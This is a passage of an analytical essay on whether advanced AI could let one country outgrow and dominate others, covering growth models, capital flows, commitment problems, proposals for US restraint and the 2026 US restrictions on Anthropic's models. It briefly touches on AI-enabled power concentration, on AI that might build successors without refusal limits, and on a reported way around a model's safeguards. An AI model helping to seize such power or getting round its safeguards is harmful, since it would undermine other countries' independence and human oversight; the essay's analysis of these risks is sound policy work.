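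The rivals would also have to stay together. The 75 per cent includes China, India, Japan and the European Union, and many of these countries trust Washington more than they trust Beijing. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) quotes an American strategy document that puts US output at $30 trillion and its allies' and partners' output at $35 trillion, together more than half the world economy. If those allies sided with the United States, it would belong to the larger bloc. Europe and Japan could therefore matter more to the outcome than any single rising power.

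The United States might also pass 50 per cent of world output alone if it got advanced AI first. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar increase would take the American share from 25 per cent to about 70 per cent. The eightfold increase here applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would rise from one third to about 2.7, because a 25 per cent share can't itself rise eightfold. The comparison is loose, since Britain started with a small share and had much more room to multiply it.

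### Whether the leader could do without other countries

A country with more than half of world output might still need things it can't make. The United States designs the leading AI chips, but it relies on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture most of them and on ASML in the Netherlands for the machines that print the finest circuits. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to repeat decades of work done in other countries.

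Davidson accepts that a leader would lose a lot by ending trade with its rivals, but thinks it might do so anyway. In his example, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with an output of 60 and rivals with 40 would fall to 20 and about 13, so the leader would keep its 60 per cent share. If its output then doubled every year, it would recover the loss in about 19 months. Because it could end trade and recover, the leader might also negotiate terms that preserved its lead, or reduce its dependence gradually to avoid a sudden loss.

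The example assumes that everyone loses the same proportion of output. If the rivals' output only halved, both sides would have 20 and the leader would have lost its advantage. The smaller side can sometimes do without the trade more easily, as China showed with rare earths in 2025. A rival that controls an essential step in making chips or robots could have far more leverage than its share of world output suggests, at least until the leader learned to replace it.

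### Whether rivals could copy fast enough

Rivals can also copy what the leader invents. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades partly because they could adopt technology that others had developed. Davidson considers this technological diffusion the most serious objection to his argument. It undermines the assumption that makes the blocs diverge, because a large economy gains little from doing more research if everyone else soon has the results.

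AI advances have already spread from leading companies to their rivals. Davidson says that OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, with a chart showing that it did better with more computing time, made similar systems much easier to build. DeepSeek copied American training methods for its R1 model and improved on them. Customers who buy access to an AI system can collect its answers and train their own models on them, and buyers of robots and chips can take them apart to learn how they work.

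To stop this, a government would have to block sales that its own companies badly wanted to make. The US government already restricts exports of AI chips and has withheld particular models, but a general ban on selling AI abroad would cost American companies much of their revenue and could drive their customers to Chinese competitors. Davidson thinks such an effort is most likely if a small group seizes power in the leading country, or if the United States and its allies try to outgrow authoritarian states. In the second case, the bloc would include other democracies, and the countries outside it would include China, the rising power most able to resist.

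One reply is that copying might be too slow to matter. Suppose AI made the leader's research 100 times faster, while engineers elsewhere still needed a year to take a new product apart and learn to make it. In that year, the leader would make as much progress as human researchers make in a century, and the copy would be obsolete before it went on sale. Spying would also become harder if AI systems did the research and few people knew the secrets.

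The reply is convincing if the copiers have only human engineers. If they have good AI too, it should speed up copying as well as invention, especially since a finished product gives them a head start. Their chances of keeping up therefore depend largely on access to the leader's best systems or others nearly as good. If several American companies compete to sell AI in Germany, German manufacturers can use it to imitate American products. A single company that developed both the AI and the products would have good reason to forbid that.

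Fast research also doesn't necessarily mean fast construction. Suppose a leader with 25 per cent of the world's machinery starts building with advanced robots six months before anyone else. By the time the others begin, its share will have risen to about 32 per cent if its machinery doubles every year, or about 96 per cent if it doubles every month.

Davidson originally estimated a doubling time of about a year for the period just after AI could do all human work. He uses a similar calculation to ask whether one company could outgrow the world. A company with $1 trillion of machinery that doubled every month would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns. He considered this unlikely, though he later judged it more plausible because AI might first improve itself far beyond human level. Nobody has built factories that reproduce nearly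 this fast, so monthly doubling is much more speculative than fast research.

### Robots built on foreign soil

Even a country far ahead in AI would probably want to use it abroad, because most of the world's factories, mines and workers are in other countries. Davidson imagines American AI systems telling workers in Germany how to use existing machines to build advanced robots. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany. The leader's own companies would spread productive capacity around the world as they pursued profit.

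The profits might still go to the United States. If one American company had a monopoly on the best AI, it could charge German manufacturers nearly everything they gained from using it. If several companies competed, the Germans might keep most of the gains. American companies could also use their profits to buy foreign factories, or program their AI not to help foreigners copy American technology. The output of factories in Germany would count towards German GDP whoever owned them, but Germany's national income would rise much less if the owners were American.

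Germany could at least tax the factories and might seize them in an emergency. But if the factories depended on instructions from AI systems in America, the US government might be able to shut them down first. Production abroad is therefore a stronger check when the host country has its own AI that can run the machines.

### Allies, armies and outer space

An alliance that outgrew the rest of the world would set a worrying precedent for its own members. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of world output. If 51 of them trade only with each other and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may refuse to join the group of 51.

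He doubts that this fear would stop an alliance with a shared ideology, or one whose members could use AI to make binding promises. The fear wouldn't stop a single country either, since the government could prevent any part from breaking away. American allies have more reason to worry than he allows. By the figures in the American strategy document, the United States produces about 46 per cent of the bloc's output. A modest further gain would give it a majority, and it could then repeat the process against its allies. After the tariffs of 2025, the allies could hardly count on shared values to prevent this.

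Outgrowing other countries is also different from dominating them. A country with 5 per cent of world output may still have nuclear weapons. Davidson deliberately leaves out whether other countries would use force to stop the leader, but they would have a strong reason to act early if they could see their position steadily worsening.

An economic lead might also be temporary, because the leader would eventually run out of things to invent and others would catch up. Davidson suggests the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would have an enormous advantage. Even a brief lead might be decisive if the first country to arrive could take nearly everything, but if a country with 60 per cent of world output could claim only 60 per cent of the solar system, it would keep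 its position without improving it.

### Capital that flows to the leader

Economists who model AI with more conventional growth also find that it can favour the United States, but by much less. *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) divides the world into 17 regions with their own populations, taxes and productivity. Each year, every region chooses between its old production methods and more automated ones that use more capital and less labour. Investors can move capital freely to wherever it earns most.

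In the "transformative" scenario, capital's share of American income rises from 34 per cent in 2017 to 60 per cent in 2050. The United States automates at once because its wages are high, and capital flows in from the rest of the world. China waits until 2042 because machines save less money where labour is cheap. In 2050 the United States produces 26.7 per cent of world output, compared with 14.3 per cent if automation continues at its recent pace. World output is only 2 per cent higher than in that case, so most of the American gain comes from investment that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

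| Share of world output in 2100 | Automation at its recent pace | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.4% | 25.3% |
| China | 14.9% | 16.9% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 3.9% | 2.4% |

These shares adjust for differences in prices between countries, so the American share starts below the 25 per cent that Davidson uses. The United States never comes close to producing half of world output. Its economy grows by about 4.7 per cent a year until 2050 and 2 per cent a year after that. In this model, automation does not speed up research and stops advancing in 2050, so the model leaves out the main cause of the accelerating growth that Davidson describes.

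Several assumptions favour the United States. Benzell and colleagues give it higher productivity than China throughout the century and let Chinese savings leave freely, although Beijing restricts outflows. China's long delay is also hard to believe, because its factories are already installing robots rapidly. Such long-range forecasts are very sensitive to their assumptions. *The Future of Global Economic Power* (2022), an earlier paper by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, gave India a third of world output in 2100 under one assumption about productivity, and India and China together only 16 per cent under another.

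The direction of capital flows matters for a rising power that hopes to grow on foreign money. In the transformative scenario, the world interest rate is 7.4 per cent in 2050, compared with 2.8 per cent if automation continues at its recent pace. Foreign loans would become much more expensive, and a country that let capital move freely could lose its own savings to the leader.

Researchers at the International Monetary Fund report similar worries from a workshop where about 50 economists and AI specialists discussed the next five years (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026, *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*). Participants expected capital to move towards countries with reliable energy, clear rules and good infrastructure, and manufacturing to return to rich countries as robots reduced the value of cheap labour. These were participants' judgements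 about two imagined scenarios, not IMF forecasts.

Only partial signs of this have appeared so far. Allen, Caruso Bloeck and colleagues (2026), in *External Sector Report*, find that real interest rates have risen since 2023, partly because of American investment in technology. But they attribute America's foreign borrowing mainly to low government saving, and the borrowing fell slightly in 2025 while technology investment grew.

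Some of the money spent on AI in the United States goes abroad to pay for equipment. In early 2026 the four largest exporters of AI hardware, South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand, beat the IMF's growth forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points, according to Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026). South Korea's economy grew at an annual rate of 7.5 per cent. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) adds that assembly is moving towards Southeast Asia and India. A country can therefore gain from the leader's investment boom by making something the leader needs, even while capital flows to the leader.

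### The cost of adopting AI late

A country may fall far behind even if it eventually adopts everything the leader invents. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), published by an American philanthropic funder, estimates how much a delay would cost. It uses a standard model of automation:

Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1−f))^(1−f)

In a growth model based on capital, labour and the fraction of tasks that machines do, growth speeds up as machines take over more tasks, because a country can keep adding machines but has a limited number of people. In the model's central scenario, automation takes 15 years in the leading economies and growth reaches 18 per cent a year. Poorer countries follow the same path ten years later.

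A fixed delay leaves a country further behind when the leader grows faster. A country ten years ahead of another is 22 per cent richer if it has been growing by 2 per cent a year, but more than five times richer if it has been growing by 18 per cent. After 25 years, average income in developing countries other than China is about a fifth of what it would have been if they had automated immediately, though they are still much better off than today. If growth stays high everywhere, the gap stops widening but does not close.

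The essay gives low wages as a reason to expect poor countries to adopt robots later. A robot that costs $50,000 a year would save money if it replaced a worker who earns $65,000 in Seattle, but lose money if it replaced one who earns $2,000 in Lilongwe, Malawi. Poor countries also pay more to borrow and often lack reliable electricity. The internet reached them about six years after it reached rich countries, but they took much longer to use new technologies as intensively as rich countries did.

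This delay is most troubling for the open bloc with 75 per cent of world output. Many of its members would not automate at the same time as the leader, so the bloc's total output would overstate how fast it could grow. If robots made cheap labour a poor basis for exports, free trade would also help these members less than it helped earlier rising powers. Coefficient Giving concedes that its conclusion depends on robots doing most physical work. If AI automated only mental work, poor countries could specialise in physical work, and the gap would matter much less.

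*AI meets trade* (2026), a paper from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, makes much more cautious assumptions. It estimates that AI will add 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in income per person over the next decade in the OECD and other large economies. Countries slow to adopt AI still gain from cheaper imports. In *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues also expect uneven gains, with AI's effect on growth in rich countries possibly more than double its effect in the poorest.

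| Analysis | Effect of AI on growth | What crosses borders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Keeps accelerating | Nothing between blocs, in the basic case | The largest bloc eventually produces almost everything |
| Coefficient Giving | Rises to 18% a year | Technology, after ten years | Late adopters have a fifth of the income they could have had |
| Benzell and colleagues | US growth averages 4.7% a year until 2050 | Capital, freely | The United States produces about a quarter of world output |
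| *AI meets trade* | Adds up to 0.95 points a year | Goods | Gains are uneven, but trade spreads some of them |

Researchers disagree mostly about whether AI can automate both research and physical work, and whether the results would stay in one country. An extra percentage point of growth in the leading country would delay a rising power from catching up without ruling it out. Davidson's result requires growth many times faster and barriers that keep technology in the country. Each is uncertain, and both together are less likely than either alone, though a government with a large enough lead might find the barriers easier to impose.

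### Whether immigrants would still matter

If machines did more of the work, foreign workers might add less to a country's growth. In the earlier growth-accounting example, 1 per cent more capital added 0.4 percentage points to growth and 1 per cent more workers added 0.6. In the transformative scenario, capital's share of income is 60 per cent, so 1 per cent more capital would add 0.6 points and 1 per cent more workers would add 0.4.

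Barhoumi and colleagues report that participants in the IMF workshop expected that if AI spread rapidly, migrants would matter less economically and governments would face more pressure to keep them out. If AI spread slowly, workers who lost their jobs might instead move to countries that had not yet automated the same tasks.

Yet growth accounting can understate the value of immigrants, because it treats capital as fixed. When investors can move money freely, more workers attract more machines, and output may rise almost in proportion to the workforce even if labour receives a small share of income. Benzell and colleagues find that ending American immigration after 2025 would leave the US population 36 per cent smaller in 2100 and its output 39 per cent smaller. The American share of world output would fall from 14.4 to 9.2 per cent. They ran this test only with automation at its recent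 pace, so we can't infer from it how much immigration would matter with transformative AI. But it suggests that workers remain valuable as long as some important jobs need people. Immigration would add little to the size of a country's economy only when machines can do nearly everything.

### Sites for computing

An open country might have more to gain from hosting data centres. In 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing power, China 14 per cent and the European Union less than 5 per cent, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. They modelled the returns on a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries and found that companies care most about how soon they can switch it on. In the United States, a year's delay costs about $550 million, or 5.5 per cent of the project's lifetime value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost less.

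A data centre takes about 22 months to go from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 per cent of the investment and cost much the same everywhere, so cheap land and labour make little difference. If India could build a year faster, it would rise from fifth to second in the ranking. Allowing foreigners to invest is therefore of limited use if they then have to wait years for a grid connection.

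The United States has reasons to want data centres abroad. Its grid is short of spare capacity, many Americans oppose new data centres near their homes, and some foreign customers must keep their data in their own countries. Hosting these data centres could give other countries some influence, because they can tax them, regulate them and, in a crisis, shut them down. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that even a country or bloc with less than a tenth of the world's computing power could do real damage by taking it offline.

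But the foreign company that built the data centre usually still operates it. The host country doesn't automatically control the AI models inside, which soon fall behind without updates. It also needs foreign suppliers to replace the chips. China's problem, by contrast, is making enough chips. It generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States, but in 2025 it probably made no more than 4 per cent as many AI chips.

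Governments may also give away much of what they hope to gain. India offers foreign operators a 20-year tax holiday, which could save a single 100-megawatt data centre more than half a billion dollars. The Gulf states have money and build quickly, but in March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want Washington to spread the sites among democratic allies instead, partly to tie those allies more closely to American technology. Hosting sites the United States needed would give the allies leverage that China and other rivals would not share.

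## Whether a country with overwhelming AI would keep its promises

A country that outgrew the rest of the world could leave other countries alone, and its government could promise this in advance. Other governments would have to decide whether to believe the promise while they were still strong enough to act. Political scientists call this a commitment problem and studied it long before anyone applied the idea to AI.

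### Why a rising state is hard to believe

War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so there is nearly always some deal that each would prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why rational governments may fail to reach it. They may bluff about their strength or determination, or one of them may be unable to promise credibly that it will keep the deal.

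Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that broken promises become a cause of war when shifts in power are large and rapid. Suppose states A and B divide an income of 100 a year. A war would permanently reduce that income to 80 a year and give all of it to the winner. A has a 40 per cent chance of winning now and an 80 per cent chance from next year.

| Outcome | A's yearly income | B's yearly income |
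|---|---|---|
| War now, on average | 32 | 48 |
| Permanent equal division | 50 | 50 |
| The most B can get from next year | 64 | 36 |

Both states would rather divide the income equally than fight. But from next year A could expect 64 from a war, so it would no longer settle for 50. B can foresee this. Even if A handed over the whole 100 this year, B would get only 36 a year afterwards, so B would do better to attack now.

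A slower shift gives A time to compensate B. If B values each year's income 5 per cent less than the previous year's, one year at 100 followed by 36 a year is worth as much as a steady 39. Five years at 100 before the drop to 36 would be worth slightly more than a steady 50, and B expects only 48 from war. Gradual concessions can therefore keep the peace during a rise that takes decades. They would help much less if AI let an economy double in months.

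B can fear A's power without expecting an attack or thinking badly of A's leaders. Fearon argues that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. In 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise never to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise later. Fearon thinks this worry made Germany more willing to risk war, though it probably did not cause the war by itself.

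AI could make the problem worse than it was for earlier leading states. The postwar bargain Ikenberry describes appeals to a leader that expects its advantage to shrink, so a government that expects AI to widen its lead has little reason to offer such a bargain.

Fearon does see one solution, in which the rising state gives away some of the sources of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains. The AI equivalent would be sharing chips or models. Dividends would help only if the recipients could turn the money into power.

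### How the United States might show restraint

Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They are unsure whether such an advantage is possible, but a rival that feared one might attack even if it wasn't. They recommend that the United States consider restraint in its own interest, because it could prevent a very damaging war.

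A government can try to prove its intentions by accepting a loss. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds of loss, according to when the loss occurs and whether the government's later behaviour affects it.

| Kind of cost | When the government pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | Damage to its reputation after a public pledge |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Money already spent on AI that respects other countries' sovereignty |
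| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Continued spending on the same work |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Valuable assets that a third party holds |

Sunk and installment costs cannot by themselves show that a government is restrained. Suppose a preventive war would cost each side 20, and dominating the rival would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government but nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would pay up to 20 to avoid the war. The aggressive one would pay up to 120, because it would also be buying the chance to dominate later. It would match any payment the restrained government was willing to make, so the rival could not tell from the payment which kind of government it faced.

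Tying hands could stop even the aggressive government, but only if the penalty for breaking the promise were at least 100. American voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to China, especially if they gained from it. Foreign governments could do little to a country that no longer needed them. A penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. Reducible costs have the same problem, although they don't depend on anyone's willingness to punish.

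The type shift problem is that motives change. A president who sincerely promises restraint may think differently once domination is within reach, and will eventually leave office. If the rival counts domination as a loss of 100 and war as a loss of 20, it does better to attack when it puts the chance of such a change above 20 per cent. That threshold depends heavily on how much harm war would do. Attacking a nuclear-armed country could be almost as disastrous for the rival as domination, and the rival would then tolerate a much higher risk.

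A government could avoid both problems by making domination impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For example, it might build only AI systems that refuse to help overpower another country, whoever gives the order. Nobody yet knows how to make AI refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to rule out hidden data centres and inspect systems that Washington wants to keep secret. Even a system that reliably refused such orders might invent something in ordinary research that the military could use, or help build a successor without the same limits.

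The measures the United States could take soon are weaker. It could appoint officials with a record of restraint, write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, and give Congress more say over the use of force. Such laws would need careful wording. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required the president to consult Congress about combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A similar law might not cover a first strike by AI weapons, which might involve no members of the armed forces and be over within a week.

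Patell and Guest's most interesting idea is to put AI chips in escrow. The United States would keep a large number of chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. American forces might try to take the chips back, but they would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. The United States would also have to add chips as it grew richer, or losing them would stop mattering. Patell and Guest admit that the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

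They are more hopeful about uncertain rivals. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy other states. Suppose the rival gives each of these a 60 per cent chance if the earlier ones hold. The combined chance is about 22 per cent, just above the 20 per cent threshold. If modest measures persuaded the rival to lower the last figure to 50 per cent, the combined chance would fall to 18 per cent and it would hold back. Reassurance might also only need to last until the rival caught up.

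This is a good reason to start early, while the doubts are still large. But if AI keeps improving, the first two doubts will shrink and more will depend on the promise. Some measures could also backfire. New rules for weapons designed by AI, for instance, might lead China to think the United States was about to have them.

### Whether shareholders and immigrants would make promises stronger

Patell and Guest do not discuss foreign shareholders or immigrants, but their categories can cover both. A government that seized foreigners' shares would frighten off new investors, alarm American shareholders and invite other countries to seize American property. It would suffer these consequences only if it broke its promise, so foreign shareholding is a way of tying hands. Foreign shareholding restrains the government only as long as those consequences would still harm it.

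AI could make the economic losses from breaking a promise hurt much less by speeding up growth. A country that grows by 2 per cent a year needs about two years to make up a loss of 4 per cent of its output, but a country whose output doubles every year needs about three weeks. The temptation to break promises would also grow as the assets at stake became more valuable. A one-fifth stake in Anthropic is now worth about $280 billion, but it would be worth $28 trillion if the company became a hundred times more valuable.

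Opposition at home might last longer than pressure from abroad, because the American shareholders and courts that Bostrom's Open Global Investment relies on would still be there. But they would protect property, and other countries also want to stay independent. The United States could, for example, pay Indian shareholders everything it owed them and still dictate India's foreign policy.

Resident foreigners constrain a government in a similar way. Expelling them would badly hurt a country whose hospitals and laboratories depended on their work, but would do much less harm if machines could replace them. Immigrants who become citizens may have a more lasting influence because their votes can affect what the government wants as well as what it would lose by breaking a promise. This influence could help with the type shift problem, though it is a weak safeguard in an emergency. During the Second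 World War the United States interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, about two thirds of whom were American citizens.

Property that a powerful state owns abroad restrains it better than property that foreigners own within its borders. An American data centre in India works somewhat like Patell and Guest's escrow, because India could seize it. If Indians own shares in an American company, the United States could seize those shares. A rising power that wants leverage over the dominant one would therefore do better to host its assets than to buy them, provided they are valuable enough that the dominant power would mind losing them.

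### Who could use the best models in 2026

The United States has not yet had to choose whether to dominate its rivals, but in 2026 it had to decide who could use its best AI. In April Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit flaws in software. Anthropic named Apple, Google and JPMorganChase among its partners. Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* reports that the first list included no company or government outside the United States.

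The White House then rejected a plan to add about 70 companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Decoder. Officials worried about security and feared that more users would leave the government too little computing power. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic denied that computing power was a constraint. On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, according to its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

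Ten days later the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards and thought the danger was minor. To be sure of complying, it shut off both models for all customers, including Americans.

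Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that Gartner, a research firm, called the US export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, in a letter quoted by Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Access began to return the next day.

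Foreign shareholders would have kept their shares and their claim on Anthropic's profits but lost the use of its models. Even a majority of the votes would not have preserved their access, because the company had to obey the order whoever owned it. A 1 per cent stake, like that of Singapore's GIC, would have given Singapore's ministries no more access than those of a country with no shares. Living in the United States did not give foreigners access either.

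An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions how well export law fitted the order, so an owner who sued might have had a chance. But the lawsuit would probably have taken longer than 18 days.

This was a mild test because Washington had not promised foreigners these models and gave a security reason for withholding them. The quick reversal might suggest that the ban was doing the United States too much harm. The risk analysis firm RANE (2026) warned that such limits could shift foreign sales to Chinese competitors. Leicht told Axios, however, that no other country, including China, was close enough in data centres or chip production to make the Trump administration reconsider. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had used the time to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove 2026), so Washington restored access on its own terms.

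Foreigners also benefited because American customers had lost the models too and wanted them back. A government that could cut off only foreigners would face less pressure to restore access. The American government has since gained a more regular way of controlling releases. Under pressure from the administration, OpenAI at first released its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that the government had vetted. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the government's framework for advanced models as voluntary "in name only".

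### Whether to seek access or build at home

Leicht expects more restrictions. Governments and AI companies worry that foreigners will copy the best models or misuse them, and there may not be enough computing power for everyone. He is most concerned about middle powers, countries such as Germany and Japan that have advanced economies but no leading AI company. Even a two-month delay could matter in cyber defence or financial trading, where a country's AI has to beat its opponent's.

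He nevertheless advises these countries not to aim for self-sufficiency. They lack the money and the concentration of talent to catch up, and the leaders use their models and revenue to pull further ahead. A government that made its companies use inferior domestic AI would raise their costs, so it would soon have to protect them from foreign competition as well. South Korea and Taiwan temporarily protected their industries and then returned successfully to world markets, but they were growing faster than the countries they competed with. An ageing middle power that shut out the best AI would probably grow more slowly than the rest of the world, and returning to world markets would become more painful each year.

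Leicht proposes that middle powers bargain for access to AI. A country could offer American companies land, electricity and political support for data centres in return for guaranteed use of the models that run there. He thinks Washington would find such a deal hard to break because it would lose computing power that American companies had already paid for. A country can also make something that AI developers can't easily replace, as the Netherlands does with ASML's machines and South Korea does with advanced memory chips. German, Italian and Japanese manufacturers could help turn AI's designs into robots and medicines.

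In Patell and Guest's terms, the data centres would tie America's hands, but only while the United States needed its partners. The AI those partners were helping to run might design a substitute for ASML's machines, or make a few foreign data centres unimportant. Leicht accepts that no such advantage is permanent and that his plan requires "deeply entrenched technological dependence". He hopes it would give countries time and resources to find their next advantage.

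The June order is the best evidence for the other side. A company that relied on Fable lost it in an evening, through no fault of its own, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system behind the decision arbitrary. A domestic model could protect a country against this without matching the best American one. Suppose American AI adds 10 per cent to a country's output and a domestic model would add 6 per cent. Having the domestic model would reduce the loss from a cutoff from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, making an American threat less than half as strong. By Hirschman's reasoning, the country could then bargain harder for access to the better model.

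Leicht's objections are much stronger against a closed market than against a reserve of this kind. A government could pay for a domestic model, use it in essential services and let private companies buy whatever worked best. Several countries could share the cost. They could also keep copies of openly published models, which no government can recall, although Leicht notes that Chinese companies seem to be publishing fewer of theirs.

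The reserve would probably run on American-designed chips, which Washington could also stop selling, though it can't switch off a delivered chip as easily as an online service. The reserve would help least in cyber defence, where a second-best model may lose. Most middle powers would therefore do better with both a modest reserve and a deal for American access than with either alone. They should seek the deal soon, because they can ask for more while American companies are still short of sites and electricity.
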